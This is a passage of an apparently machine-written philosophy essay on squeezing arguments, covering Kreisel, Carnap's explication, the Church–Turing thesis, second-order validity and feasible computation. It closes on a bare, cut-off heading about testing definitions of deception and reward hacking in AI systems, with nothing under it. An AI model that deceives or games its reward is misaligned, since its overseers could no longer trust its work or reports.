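- The workspace is a finite network of cells, each containing a symbol. Labelled arrows lead from a cell to its neighbours, with a fixed limit on how many arrows leave any cell. The network can grow.
- At each step, the agent works only on an active patch, which consists of the cells within a fixed number of arrows of some central cell. The agent can replace this patch with another of limited size, changing both the symbols and the arrows.
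- The centre of the patch moves only a limited distance along the network between steps.
- A finite list of instructions says how to change each type of patch, where to go next and when to stop.
- Further finite instructions say how to write in the input and read off the result.

Each algorithm can have its own limits, and they can be as large as you like.

For example, to insert a digit between two others, the agent replaces a patch in which cell A points to cell B with one in which A points to a new cell C and C points to B. On a full stretch of Turing's tape, the agent would have to move every later symbol one square along.

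The limits ensure that a finite list of instructions is enough. If at most three arrows leave each cell and the patch extends two arrows from its centre, the patch has at most 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 cells. There are finitely many ways to connect up to 13 cells and fill them from a finite alphabet.

A function is KU-computable if some procedure of this kind computes it. Smith's second bridging premise is that every algorithmically computable function is KU-computable. He defends it by arguing that a limited agent couldn't follow an algorithm that broke the conditions. The agent couldn't tell infinitely many basic symbols apart, take in patches of unlimited size, or know where it was after jumps of unlimited length. The wide concept only has to be necessary for the informal one, so it doesn't matter that the conditions admit some absurd procedures, such as one that replaces a patch the size of a galaxy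 in a single step.

The remaining premise, that every KU-computable function is recursive, is a theorem. Smith sketches the proof:

1. Give every possible state of the workspace a code number.
2. Let s(n, j) be the code for the state after j steps on input n. Each step makes a limited change according to a finite list, so s is primitive recursive.
3. Let s(n, j) be 0 once the computation has stopped.
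4. Search for the smallest j at which s(n, j) is 0, and read the result from the state just before it.

Everything except the search is primitive recursive, and adding such searches to the primitive recursive functions gives the recursive functions. Ackermann's function shows why the search is necessary. The state of its computation after any given number of steps can be found by a primitive recursive function, but no primitive recursive function is an upper bound on the number of steps needed.

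Smith also points out that the theorem still holds if the limits grow during the computation, provided that primitive recursive functions bound their growth. This partly answers Gödel's worry that the mind is always developing. A clerk whose attention span doubled at every step would still compute only recursive functions, if the clerk otherwise followed instructions of this kind.

### Objections to the premise about the agent

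*In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, by Bringsjord and Sundar G., finds Smith's argument inconclusive. They consider the thesis "intrinsically cognitive" and object to some of his assumptions, citing evidence about how general but limited agents solve problems. One of them had previously argued that the thesis is false because human minds hypercompute, that is, compute functions no Turing machine can.

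An objection of this kind has to target the second bridging premise, since the first is secure and the third is a theorem. Hypercomputation would not by itself refute that premise. Suppose a mathematician could see whether any program will eventually stop, which no Turing machine can work out for every program. If the mathematician did this by insight, the method would not be an algorithm in Smith's sense. Evidence that people solve problems in unexpected ways is also far from enough. To refute the premise, someone would have to turn the ability into explicit instructions that another person could follow without insight, and show that no procedure on a network of cells can solve the same problem.

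Bringsjord and Sundar G. have a better case if "effectively calculable" means whatever a human mind can reliably work out. Smith's argument does not apply to that concept. He can protect his premise by including the agent's limits in the description of the informal concept, but then his conclusion applies only to agents with those limits.

For machines, the bridging premise depends on physics, whereas Smith's depends on what we mean by following instructions. Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, analysed mechanical devices in 1980. As Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) explain in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, he assumed that a device has parts of limited complexity and that what happens in one region depends only on its neighbourhood. He justified these assumptions by physical limits on how much information fits into a region of space and on how fast a signal can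 travel. A Turing machine can simulate any device that satisfies his principles. But in idealised Newtonian mechanics a rigid rod of any length can transmit a push instantly, so the assumption about neighbourhoods fails.

### Whether postulates remove the doubt

Dershowitz and Gurevich's 2008 derivation of Church's thesis can also serve as a squeeze, with their four postulates defining the wide concept. In simplified form, the postulates are:

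1. An algorithm passes through a series of states, and each state determines the next.
2. Each state is a structure of the kind that logicians use to interpret a first-order language, and it makes no difference to the algorithm what the elements of the structure are, as long as their relations are the same.
3. The values of a fixed, finite list of expressions determine what changes at each step.
4. At the start, the algorithm has only its input and some elementary arithmetical operations.

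From these postulates, Dershowitz and Gurevich prove that every numerical function such an algorithm computes is recursive. All four postulates are needed. Without the last, an algorithm could start with a built-in operation that determines whether the nth computer program ever stops, and so compute a non-recursive function in one step.

The third postulate serves much the same purpose as Smith's limit on the size of a patch, but is more general because it also covers algorithms whose states are not networks of symbols. The doubt shifts to the postulates, as a bridging premise that each effectively calculable function is computed by some algorithm satisfying them. This is still useful, because a critic now has to say which of the four fails and give an example.

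John Conway's Game of Life, in which all the cells of a grid update at the same time according to the state of their neighbours, seems to be such an example. The number of cells that change can grow without limit, so no finite list of expressions determines all the changes in a step, and the third postulate fails. But a clerk can update the cells one at a time, and that slower procedure satisfies the postulates. The bridging premise still holds because it is about which functions people can calculate and does not require every procedure to satisfy the postulates.

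Saul Kripke's 2013 argument for the Church–Turing thesis leaves a different premise open to doubt. As Ladha and colleagues present it, Kripke treats a calculation as a special kind of deduction and assumes Hilbert's thesis, that first-order logic can express any proof. Since a computer can list all the derivations in first-order logic, a Turing machine can find the result of any calculation. Accepting Hilbert's thesis therefore gives someone a reason to accept the Church–Turing thesis, so anyone who doubts the Church–Turing thesis has a reason to examine Hilbert's thesis more carefully.

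These arguments give better support than the agreement of the 1936 definitions because each one includes a reason for thinking that nothing calculable has been left out. Kreisel thought that the agreement might conceal a systematic error. The arguments aren't fully independent, though, since all of them assume that a calculation consists of separate steps, each limited in some way. For calculation by people following instructions, that assumption seems about as safe as the premise that the rules of first-order logic preserve truth.

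### Second-order validity

On the standard interpretation of a second-order language, "all sets" means every subset of the domain. Both of Kreisel's bridging premises carry over to such a language. Dean and Kurokawa note that he stated the premise about derivable sentences for languages of every order, and his reason for the other premise did not depend on the language. But the closing theorem fails for second-order languages on this interpretation, whichever rules we choose.

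We can see why from three axioms about the natural numbers:

- Zero is not the successor of any number.
- Different numbers have different successors.
- Any set that contains zero, and the successor of each of its members, contains every number.

Let N be the conjunction of these axioms, together with the usual definitions of addition and multiplication. Richard Dedekind in effect proved in the nineteenth century that every standard structure in which N is true has the same form as the natural numbers. An arithmetical statement A is therefore true exactly when the sentence "if N, then A" is valid.

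Suppose we had rules for deriving all and only the valid second-order sentences, and a computer could check the derivations. To find out whether A is true, we could list derivations until we reached either "if N, then A" or "if N, then not-A". One of them would eventually appear, because either A or its negation is true. But "this Turing machine eventually stops" can be written as an arithmetical statement, so we would have a method for deciding which Turing machines stop. Since no such method exists, there can be no such rules.

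Just using fewer sets isn't enough. *A parametrised axiomatization for a large number of restricted second-order logics* (2022) gives a similar argument about weak second-order logic, in which the set variables range only over finite sets. If a computer could list the valid sentences of that logic, it could also list the truths of arithmetic, which is impossible.

The logician Leon Henkin found an interpretation for which the theorem does hold. A Henkin structure has its own family of sets, and "all sets" ranges over that family. The family must satisfy a comprehension principle, which requires it to contain the set of things that meet any condition the language can express. In a finite domain, the family therefore contains every subset, because we can describe any subset by listing its members. But the natural numbers have more subsets than there are conditions to describe them, so a Henkin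 structure with that domain can leave most of them out.

*Changing a semantics* (2014) explains why completeness returns. We can translate the second-order language into a first-order one with two sorts, individuals and sets, and add an axiom that sets with the same members are identical. A second-order sentence is true in all of Henkin's general models exactly when its translation follows from that axiom. The first-order completeness theorem then gives us suitable rules. If we also require comprehension, we just add more axioms.

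This saves the theorem, but it makes doubtful the premise that whatever falls under the informal concept also falls under the wide one. In some Henkin structures, N is true although the domain includes extra "numbers" that counting up from zero never reaches. The set of reachable numbers would make the third axiom false, but that set is missing from the family. A sentence "if N, then A" can therefore be true in every standard structure and false in a Henkin structure. Someone who means "all subsets" by "all sets" will call that sentence valid and reject the Henkin structure as a countermodel.

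Juliette Kennedy and Jouko Väänänen argued in 2017 that the squeezing argument works for second-order logic if the informal concept is not tied to any particular semantics. Such a concept leaves open whether "all sets" means all subsets of the domain, so a Henkin structure can be a countermodel. Both bridging premises are plausible for this concept, and the theorem holds.

This is a good repair for people who use second-order sentences without having settled what "all sets" covers, but it doesn't help a mathematician who uses N because it picks out only the natural numbers, since under Henkin's interpretation it no longer does. *Model theory of second order logic* (2025) suggests that second-order logic with Henkin models is "best compared to Peano arithmetic and ZFC set theory", which are axiomatic theories, rather than to first-order logic.

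### Feasible computation as polynomial time

Some functions are computable in principle but would take too long to compute. The Cobham–Edmonds thesis is that the feasible problems are those in the class P. A yes-or-no problem is in P if a Turing machine can solve it in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input, such as 5n³ for an input of n symbols. Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each suggested in 1965 that P was a natural class to study, but as Ladha and colleagues point out, neither said it had to be the right definition of feasibility.

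Dean and Kurokawa mention Dean's 2016 suggestion that certain arguments for this thesis could be read as squeezes. The bridging premises would have to connect feasibility to polynomial time in both directions, and simple arithmetic makes both premises look doubtful. If the fastest algorithm for one problem takes n¹⁰⁰ steps, and the fastest for another takes 1.001ⁿ steps after reading its input, then the first problem is in P and the second is not.

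| Length of input | n¹⁰⁰ | 1.001ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 10³⁰ | About 1 |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰⁰ | Under 3 |
| 20,000 | About 10⁴³⁰ | About 480 million |
| 1,500,000 | About 10⁶¹⁸ | About 10⁶⁵¹ |

At a billion steps per second, the polynomial algorithm needs about 40 trillion years for an input of two symbols, while the exponential one needs about half a second for an input of 20,000 symbols. The polynomial algorithm becomes faster only when inputs are longer than about 1.4 million symbols, and at that length both are far too slow to use. So membership in P is not enough for feasibility, and a problem outside P may be feasible for every input that anyone will ever have.

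The time hierarchy theorem shows, roughly, that a machine given substantially more time can always solve more problems, so some problems in P need polynomials of very high degree. Ladha and colleagues reply that mathematicians construct such problems only to prove that they exist, and that nearly all the problems in P that interest people have polynomials of low degree. They add that people usually improve a polynomial algorithm once somebody has found one. An algorithm for factoring polynomials published in 1982 had a bound of about n⁸, which researchers have since reduced to about n³. Ignoring constant factors, if the n³ algorithm takes one second for n = 1,000, the n⁸ algorithm takes about 32 million years on the same machine.

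This is a good reason to expect a newly discovered polynomial algorithm to become useful. But Ladha and colleagues describe it as an empirical point about a "social phenomenon", and a bridging premise must cover every problem in P, including those nobody cares about.

The other premise has a more ordinary counterexample, at least if we extend the thesis from yes-or-no problems to functions. Many people would say that finding the nth Fibonacci number is feasible, since it only takes repeated addition. But we measure running time against the length of the input. The number 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, while the millionth Fibonacci number has about 694,000. The length of the answer grows exponentially with the length of the input, so no polynomial-time algorithm could even write it down.

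### Arguments for the thesis, and where they stop

One argument for choosing P is that if one feasible program calls another at every step, the combined program should presumably be feasible too. Polynomial time meets this condition because the product of two polynomials is a polynomial. A stricter limit such as n² fails it, since an n² program that calls another n² program at every step takes about n⁴ steps.

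But the same principle also admits the cases we wanted to exclude. If n² is feasible, then so is n⁴, and by the same reasoning so are n⁸, n¹⁶ and eventually n¹²⁸. Ladha and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Dummett's similar objection to the idea of a feasible number: if n is feasible, then n + 1 should be too, but not every number can be. Closure is convenient for proving theorems about P, but it isn't a safe premise about feasibility.

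Another argument is that P does not depend much on the machine. A Turing machine with several tapes can recognise a palindrome in about n steps, while one with a single tape needs about n², but both are polynomial. The extended Church–Turing thesis says that any "reasonable" machine can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. This makes P stable, but the argument depends on which machines are reasonable. A machine that could multiply numbers of any size in one step could start with 2, square 30 times, and produce a number with more than a billion binary digits. Most people would not call such a machine reasonable. Ladha and colleagues observe that in practice theorists call a machine reasonable when a Turing machine can simulate it in polynomial time, which assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

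They therefore look for stronger arguments by adapting three that support the Church–Turing thesis.

- For Turing's argument, they imagine a clerk with only a feasible amount of time and paper. Turing's reasoning then leads to a Turing machine with a feasible time limit, but it gives no reason why that limit should be a polynomial.
- For Gandy's argument, they imagine a machine of feasible size. If it runs for f(n) steps, a Turing machine can simulate it in about f(n)² steps. They have to assume that f(n)² is feasible whenever f(n) is, and even then the limit might not be a polynomial.
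- For Kripke's argument, they replace ordinary proof with feasible mathematical proof, and first-order logic with PV, a formal theory that Stephen Cook built around polynomial-time functions. But the existing arguments that PV captures feasible proof already take feasible to mean polynomial-time.

Ladha and colleagues conclude that P may be the right explicatum but that nobody can yet show that it must be, and they offer a reason for this. Suppose we give the clerk a coin to flip and allow some mistakes. The corresponding formal class is BPP, which contains the problems that a machine with random bits can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error on any input. (Repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as we like.) Every problem in P is in BPP, but whether the two classes are the same, and so whether the coin helps, was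 still an open question when they wrote. They say that an argument precise enough to pick out P would also have to settle that question.

This last step is not convincing. We could stipulate that a feasible computation uses no coin, and then find a good argument that P is the right definition. A similar argument might show that BPP is right for computation with a coin. Together they would show that a coin lets the clerk solve more problems if and only if P and BPP differ, but they could leave open whether P and BPP differ. Turing's argument likewise justified his definition without answering every question about what Turing machines can do. The example does show that "feasible" is ambiguous between computation with and without random choices, and someone has to resolve this ambiguity before attempting a squeeze.

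The premises are easy to repair by adding an assumption, but the repair may have little value. Ladha and colleagues note that the conclusion follows immediately if we assume the clerk is limited to polynomial time. They do not identify the weakest sufficient assumption, but suspect it would be either hard to believe or tied to an unsolved problem about complexity.

### A checklist for a proposed squeeze

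These cases suggest three questions to ask about any squeezing argument, in this order.

1. **Is the informal concept sharp enough?** We should write down what it covers before choosing the formal concepts. For computation, this includes who or what is computing and whether random choices are allowed. We should then check that both bridging premises are about the same concept. It would be a mistake, for instance, to defend one second-order premise by taking "all sets" to mean all subsets, and the other by taking it to mean any suitable family of sets.
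2. **Is each bridging premise uncontroversial?** It helps to try to refute them separately. A counterexample to the premise about the narrow concept falls under that concept but not the informal one, like an n¹⁰⁰ problem that is in P but not feasible. A counterexample to the other premise falls under the informal concept but not the wide one. The defence of a premise must also not assume the definition we are testing, as the existing arguments for PV do.
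3. **Does the theorem hold?** A theorem that fails is different from one that nobody has proved. For second-order validity on the standard interpretation, no choice of rules will work. But suppose someone argued that everything in P is feasible and everything feasible is in BPP. The closing theorem would be that P equals BPP, which most computer scientists believe. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that it follows from an assumption about how large certain circuits must be, so this squeeze would be conditional on that assumption.

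Even if the answer to all three questions is yes, the result may fit more than one informal concept. Andrade-Lotero and Dutilh Novaes (2012), in *Validity, the Squeezing Argument and Alternative Semantic Systems*, study a set of rules for Aristotle's syllogisms that is sound and complete for several non-equivalent semantic systems. Bezerra and Venturi (2021), in *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions*, argue more generally that arguments like Kreisel's fail to single out one informal notion of validity. This is a reason to be careful about saying which concept a squeeze has captured, but it doesn't undermine the conclusion about extension, because every informal concept that satisfies the bridging premises has the extension that the argument gives it.

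### What an unclosed squeeze still gives

If both bridging premises hold but the theorem fails, many cases can still be classified. Anything that falls under the narrow concept is a clear positive, and anything outside the wide concept is a clear negative. Cases that fall under the wide concept but not the narrow one are in doubt.

For second-order validity on the standard interpretation, the region of doubt contains the sentences that have neither a derivation nor a countermodel. For any sound rules whose derivations a computer can check, some sentences of the form "if N, then A" are in this region. We can derive some of them by adding axioms, but others will always remain. There is also a second-order sentence that is true in all standard structures exactly if the continuum hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is a claim about how many real numbers there are, and Cohen showed that the standard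 axioms leave it open.

For feasibility, we first need to move the bounds further apart so that the bridging premises are true. Ladha and colleagues suggest dividing problems into feasible, semi-feasible and intractable. They mention running times such as 2 to the power (log₂ n)², which grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than 2ⁿ. The times below are for a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

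| Number of steps | n = 64 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | Under a thousandth of a second | About 1 second |
| 2 to the power (log₂ n)² | About 69 seconds | About 40 trillion years |
| 2ⁿ | About 585 years | More than 10²⁹⁰ years |

For inputs between these two lengths, a problem that we can solve in n³ steps is a clear positive for most purposes, and one that needs 2ⁿ steps is a clear negative. Whether a problem with the middle running time is a positive depends on how long the inputs will be and how long someone will wait.

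An unclosed squeeze also provides a test for new definitions. A definition fails if it leaves out a clear positive (undergenerates) or includes a clear negative (overgenerates). Two definitions that pass can differ only within the region of doubt, so people choosing between them know which cases to discuss. If they later widen the narrow concept or narrow the wide one, and its bridging premise still holds, the region shrinks and they can keep everything they have already settled.

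There can be a region of doubt even when the informal concept is precise. Someone who thinks that "all subsets" has a definite meaning will say that every second-order sentence is either valid or not, even if we can't always find out which. But feasibility may be vague. We can know that a program takes nine days to run and still disagree about whether that is feasible, and we can settle the disagreement only by deciding how long is too long.

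## What passing the tests shows: a useful replacement or a proved match

Carnap wanted a good replacement for an inexact concept, while Kreisel thought that people can sometimes prove a definition correct. Both spoke on the same day at the 1965 London colloquium, but the published proceedings record no exchange between them. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked with Carnap, raised the issue in a comment on Kreisel's paper.

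Bar-Hillel suggested that informal and formal rigour were close to the two steps of Carnap's method, clarifying the explicandum and providing the explicatum. He also objected to Kreisel's talk of reflection, if it meant that people can discover the hidden nature of mathematical entities by reflecting well enough.

Kreisel replied that the comparison fails because Carnap "certainly denies the possibility of informal rigour or proof". He said Carnap would not accept the problem of finding the correct explicatum and proving it correct. He thought experience had convinced Carnap that such proofs were impossible or fruitless. Kreisel offered his own examples as cases where they had worked. He also said he would leave philosophy if he thought reflection was an illusion.

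Kreisel was right that the two methods differ. Carnap's clarification can stop once people know roughly which concept they mean, whereas informal rigour has to continue until it supplies premises for a proof. But Kreisel did not always get that far himself. To argue that there is a fact about how many real numbers there are, he needed to say when a question in set theory has a definite answer. In Dean and Kurokawa's reconstruction, he defined a statement as definite if it has the same truth value in every standard structure that satisfies Zermelo's second-order axioms, and the continuum hypothesis meets this condition.

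Kreisel gave no squeezing argument for this definition. He defended it by testing it on cases, much as Carnap would have done. For example, Euclid's parallel postulate is indefinite by the corresponding test for geometry, which he thought agreed with how geometers had come to treat it. But the definition also makes the existence of some fairly small infinite levels of the set-theoretic universe indefinite, although many people's picture of sets implies that they exist. Dean and Kurokawa suspect that the definition has the wrong extension.

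### Why Carnap spoke of replacement

Carnap said that in an ordinary scientific problem, both the data and the solution are stated in exact terms. In explication, only the solution is exact, so he would call a definition satisfactory rather than right.

Carnap's view of language supported this conclusion. He held that an exact concept belongs to a "linguistic framework", a system with its own rules. The rules of arithmetic settle whether 91 is prime, but not whether to use arithmetic, which he considered a practical question. Once people have replaced a concept, it may therefore make no sense to ask whether the new one is a correct analysis of the old.

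A single concept can also have several good replacements. Justus gives the example of ecological stability, which ecologists define in at least two ways:

- **Lyapunov stability.** A community at equilibrium is stable if, however tight a limit we set on how far it may stray, it stays within that limit after any small enough disturbance.
- **Temporal stability.** A community's stability is its average total biomass (the mass of its living things) divided by the standard deviation of that total over time. If two meadows both average 500 grams per square metre, with standard deviations of 50 and 125, their stabilities are 10 and 4.

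The first definition lets ecologists use a well-developed mathematical theory, but they rarely have accurate enough models of real communities to apply it. Ecologists can measure temporal stability in a field, but that definition leaves out how a community responds to disturbance, which seems central to the idea. The same community can also be stable under one definition and unstable under another. A meadow's biomass may be steady for years only because nothing has disturbed it, even though a slight disturbance would change it drastically. Each definition is useful for different research, so it would be odd to insist that only one could be correct.

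This is a good reason to speak of replacement when a concept leaves such choices open. It doesn't show that every informal concept does.

### Strawson's objection

Strawson did not extend his complaint that replacement changes the subject to science, where he was happy for people to introduce exact concepts. Pinder (2018) explains in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* that Strawson was criticizing a certain way of treating philosophical puzzles, in which ordinary concepts seem to lead by good reasoning to an unacceptable conclusion.

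Suppose a plate feels warm to one person and cold to another. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and we have no reason to say that only one of the two people is wrong. So it seems that the plate is not really warm or cold. Strawson thought that to solve a puzzle like this we must find the mistake and explain why it didn't look like a mistake.

If we replace "warm" and "cold" with "temperature", the puzzle disappears. Temperature is what a thermometer measures and need not match anyone's sensations, so at least one of the two people has misjudged it. But we still don't know whether anyone was wrong to call the plate warm, or why the original argument seemed convincing. Strawson compared such a response to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

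Carnap answered by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some of them. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a special cutting instrument, and nobody accuses him of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife. The philosopher Patrick Maher, who defends explication, concedes that this misses the point, because Strawson's philosopher has a question about the ordinary concept, while the bacteriologist had none about pocketknives.

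Carnap also argued that people who run into philosophical puzzles understand their own words less well than they think, and cited Zeno's paradoxes about motion. Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, description and enlightenment*, reply that people used words for motion without difficulty until a philosopher misinterpreted those words. They also argue that a concept can fail to settle a strange case without being defective. If a machine turned one person into two exact copies, our concept of a person might not settle whether either copy was the original, but we have never needed it to. This seems right for everyday purposes, though anyone writing laws for a world with such machines would need a new concept.

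### Using the old and new concepts together

Maher's own defence of explication keeps the old concept in use. To find out whether an ordinary sentence is true, we replace its inexact terms with exact ones, prove or refute the new sentence, and then reason back to the old one. Maher says this can help in three ways. Writing the exact sentence may expose an ambiguity, as Popper's die example did for "confirmed". If the new concepts have matched the old ones in other cases, they will probably match in this one. We may also be able to translate the proof back into ordinary words and see whether it still convinces us.

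Schroeder and Preston object that replacing ordinary concepts with exact ones either fails or is unnecessary. If the new concept differs considerably from the old one, a proof about it may not establish anything about the original sentence. If the difference is too small to affect the argument, we could have argued in ordinary words from the start.

The second part of this objection does not apply to Turing's definition. If the Church–Turing thesis is true, "effectively calculable" and "computable by a Turing machine" describe exactly the same functions, but replacing the first phrase with the second makes a great difference to what we can prove. Turing's result about Hilbert's problem covers every possible machine, and he could reason about all of them only because he had an exact description of what a machine could do.

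The first part describes a real danger, and past agreement between the concepts protects only weakly against it. Primitive recursion matched effective calculability in every familiar case until Ackermann found his function. A successful squeeze protects much better because it shows that the two concepts agree in every case.

Pinder points out that Maher's method involves only partial explication, in which people introduce a new concept and keep the old one. Strawson's objection is strongest against full replacement, which leaves nobody using the concept that raised the question. He also thought that when the new concept is very similar to the old one, the explanation of how they are related is the useful part. Pinder agrees that we need this explanation, but adds that the new, exact concept can still be essential, because we must have it before we can prove anything about it.

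### Whether a squeeze is a proof

In August 2016, members of the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list argued about whether anyone could prove the Church–Turing thesis. Timothy Chow wrote that the thesis is not open to mathematical proof because "algorithm" is not mathematically precise. In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, Heck (2016) objected that this view ignores squeezing arguments, and argued that people should stop calling such proofs impossible in principle.

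In the same discussion, Chow (2016) replied that only part of a squeezing argument is mathematical. Suppose we agree that any exact set that faithfully represents an informal concept must contain one given set and lie within another. We can then prove things about every set between them. But to conclude anything about the informal concept, we must also affirm that it is related to such sets, and Chow said that this step is not mathematics.

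Heck answered that the argument needs only the two bridging premises, not a representing set. Heck saw no reason why the arguments for these premises could not be mathematical, unless "mathematical" just means "formal". Mathematicians proved facts about continuity long before they had a rigorous definition of it.

Smith gives a more specific example, a standard proof that some algorithmically computable functions are not primitive recursive:

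1. Every primitive recursive function has a finite definition, so a clerk can list the definitions of those that take one number. Call the functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on.
2. Let d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. To calculate d(5), the clerk finds the definition of f₅, works out its value at 5 and adds 1.
3. The function d differs from f₀ at 0, from f₁ at 1, and from every other function on the list in the same way. So d is computable but not primitive recursive.

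Textbooks call this result a theorem, although "computable" is an informal concept here. The example therefore shows that mathematicians can prove some results about informal concepts. But its only bridging premise is that a clerk following these instructions is computing something, which hardly anyone would deny. A squeezing argument for computability also needs a premise about everything a clerk could compute, and the example doesn't show that this premise is equally secure.

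In the same discussion, Jenny (2016) suggested a position between Chow's and Heck's. We cannot prove the bridging premises as we prove theorems. We know them either because they are true by virtue of our concepts or because the evidence for them is overwhelming, which Jenny compared to how we know the axioms of set theory. This seems the best account. Every proof starts from something unproved, so unproved premises do not disqualify a squeeze. But someone who doubts a bridging premise has no reason to accept the conclusion, even though the theorem is proved. This matters much more than whether we call the whole argument mathematics.

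### An informal concept may already be precise

Chow later invented a story in which people mistake a theorem for an informal thesis. Mathematicians on Earth call a set of points compact if, whenever a collection of open regions covers it, finitely many of those regions already do. Chow's Martians have no definition of "compact" but can recognise a compact set when they see one. They once thought that the compact sets were those made by joining finitely many closed intervals of finite length. Then one of them thought of the set containing 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They all agreed that it was compact, although it consists of infinitely many separate points.

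The Martians now believe that the compact sets are exactly the closed and bounded ones, meaning those that contain all their limit points and fit within a finite distance. They call this a thesis because they think "compact" is an informal term. On Earth it is the Heine–Borel theorem. Chow asked whether Jenny thought the Church–Turing thesis might also be a theorem that nobody has recognised as one.

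Jenny accepted the story, except for its claim that "algorithm" is imprecise as well as informal. "Red" is imprecise because some shades are borderline, but Jenny did not think there were any borderline algorithms. If that is right, the informal concept already has a definite extension, so Carnap's reason for denying that a definition can be correct does not apply.

Computability may be a precise concept once people have settled, as Smith does, that they mean step-by-step calculation by someone with limited abilities. But even if it is precise, the Martians cannot prove their thesis until somebody says what they mean by "compact" and the others agree, which would give them their bridging premise.

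### Same extension, different meaning

A successful squeeze shows that an informal concept has the same extension as two formal ones, but not that it has the same meaning as either. In Kreisel's argument, "has a derivation" and "is true in every structure whose domain is a set" apply to the same first-order sentences. They differ in meaning, since one is about rules and the other about interpretations. "Valid" therefore can't mean the same as both, and the squeeze gives no reason to think it means one rather than the other.

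This distinction matters for the paradox of analysis, the puzzle of how an analysis can be both correct and informative. Carnap illustrated the paradox with two statements. "The concept brother is identical with the concept male sibling" seems informative, while "The concept brother is identical with the concept brother" is trivial. Yet if the first statement is true, both seem to mean the same thing. A similar pair is "Validity is identical with truth in all structures whose domains are sets" and "Validity is identical with validity."

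Kreisel could not give Carnap's answer, that a replacement need only be similar, because he had described informal rigour as close to old-fashioned conceptual analysis. Dean and Kurokawa know of no place where he gave another. They suggest he could have said that a squeezing argument establishes only that the informal concept and the formal definition have the same extension. Its conclusion can then be both correct and surprising, as many theorems are. The argument also explains why the extensions coincide, which a long list of matching cases would not.

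This is a good answer to the paradox, but it means that a squeeze shows only what a concept applies to. Many philosophers also expect an analysis to explain what the concept is.

### Rescorla on computable functions

Robin Gandy wrote that Turing had provided the definitive meaning of "computable function", and Gödel and Wilfried Sieg also credited him with an analysis of the concept. Rescorla disagrees in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*. He accepts Church's thesis that the computable functions of natural numbers are exactly the recursive ones, but he thinks an analysis should also capture the concept's meaning, without using the concept itself. He argues that no analysis based on Turing's work meets all three requirements for functions of numbers: the right extension, the right meaning and no circularity.

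The difficulty is that Turing machines work on symbols. Suppose a machine doubles the number of strokes on its tape. If *n* strokes stand for the number *n*, it computes 2*n*. But if one stroke stands for 0, two strokes for 1 and so on, the same machine computes 2*n* + 1. We have to choose a notation before we can say which function a machine computes.

Some notations would make impossible tasks look easy. Number all computer programs, and let strings with an even number of strokes name the programs that eventually stop, in order, while strings with an odd number name the rest. If programs 0, 3 and 4 stop and programs 1, 2 and 5 do not, the notation begins like this:

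| Number of strokes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number it names | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Does that program stop? | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

In the new notation, a machine can tell whether any program stops by checking whether the number of strokes is even. No Turing machine can decide this in ordinary notation. The trick is useless in practice, because nobody can write "5" in the new notation without already knowing which of programs 0 to 5 stop. But Turing's limits on the clerk concern only how the clerk handles symbols, so they do not exclude this notation.

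Rescorla therefore also requires that the clerk be able to work out mechanically which number each string names. This excludes the strange notation and gives an argument for Church's thesis. For any computable function of numbers, a clerk can read a string of strokes as a number, calculate the function and write the result in strokes. This procedure turns strings into strings mechanically. If Turing was right about what clerks can do with symbols, a Turing machine can do the same, so the function is recursive.

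The new requirement is fine in an argument for Church's thesis, but it makes an analysis circular, because "work out mechanically" is the idea we wanted to analyse. We could avoid the circle by naming one notation, such as ordinary strokes. The extension would then be right, but the definition would leave out what calculation in strokes shares with calculation in Roman numerals or the Babylonians' base 60.

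A better proposal, which Rescorla takes from Stewart Shapiro, is to allow any notation in which adding one is a mechanical operation on the numerals. The strange notation fails this requirement because we cannot get from the numeral for 4 to the numeral for 5 without knowing whether program 5 stops. The requirement is not circular, because it concerns only operations on strings, and Rescorla agrees that Turing may have analysed those successfully.

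Rescorla concedes that this comes much closer to a satisfying analysis, but he objects that it lets in some unreadable notations if a number may have several numerals. Even when each number has only one, he thinks a notation is suitable because we can read it, and that being able to add one is a consequence. Requiring only one numeral for each number easily avoids the first objection. The second depends on what it takes to "capture the meaning" of a concept, which Rescorla admits is unclear. People can disagree about this and still agree on which functions are computable.

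### Which standard suits which purpose

Ecologists who want to compare meadows need a useful replacement for "stable", and Carnap's criteria are the right way to choose one. They don't have to prove that temporal stability matches what people meant by "the balance of nature". But if an older claim about stable communities used "stable" in a different sense, they have to test that claim again.

A match in extension matters when someone wants to apply a theorem to the informal concept, although a match in one direction may be enough. To show that no effective method solves Hilbert's problem, Turing needed the premise that machines can compute every effectively calculable function. His conclusion would still have followed if his definition had also included some functions that nobody could calculate. To show that an effective method does exist for some problem, we need the converse premise,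 that whatever a machine can compute is effectively calculable. So anyone relying on a theorem should check which half of the squeeze it needs, because a proof of the easier half does not support a conclusion that depends on the harder one.

To resolve a puzzle about an existing concept, we have to examine that concept. Pinder's main example is the argument that I don't know I am sitting in a chair, because a vivid dream could feel exactly the same. Suppose a philosopher replaces "knowledge" with a concept that requires only a true belief formed in a reliable way. My belief about the chair may meet that condition, so the puzzle no longer arises, but we still haven't explained why it seemed that I didn't know. The same replacement could be very useful for classifying beliefs by how people form them. Pinder sees nothing wrong with one philosopher pursuing both projects and using a different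 definition for each.

Stating what a word means is harder, since the definition must also avoid circularity and fit the way people understand the word. A squeezing argument can rule out definitions with the wrong extension, but several with the right one may remain. For "valid", these include "derivable" and "true in every structure whose domain is a set", and choosing between them requires a different kind of argument.

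## Testing definitions of deception and reward hacking in AI systems

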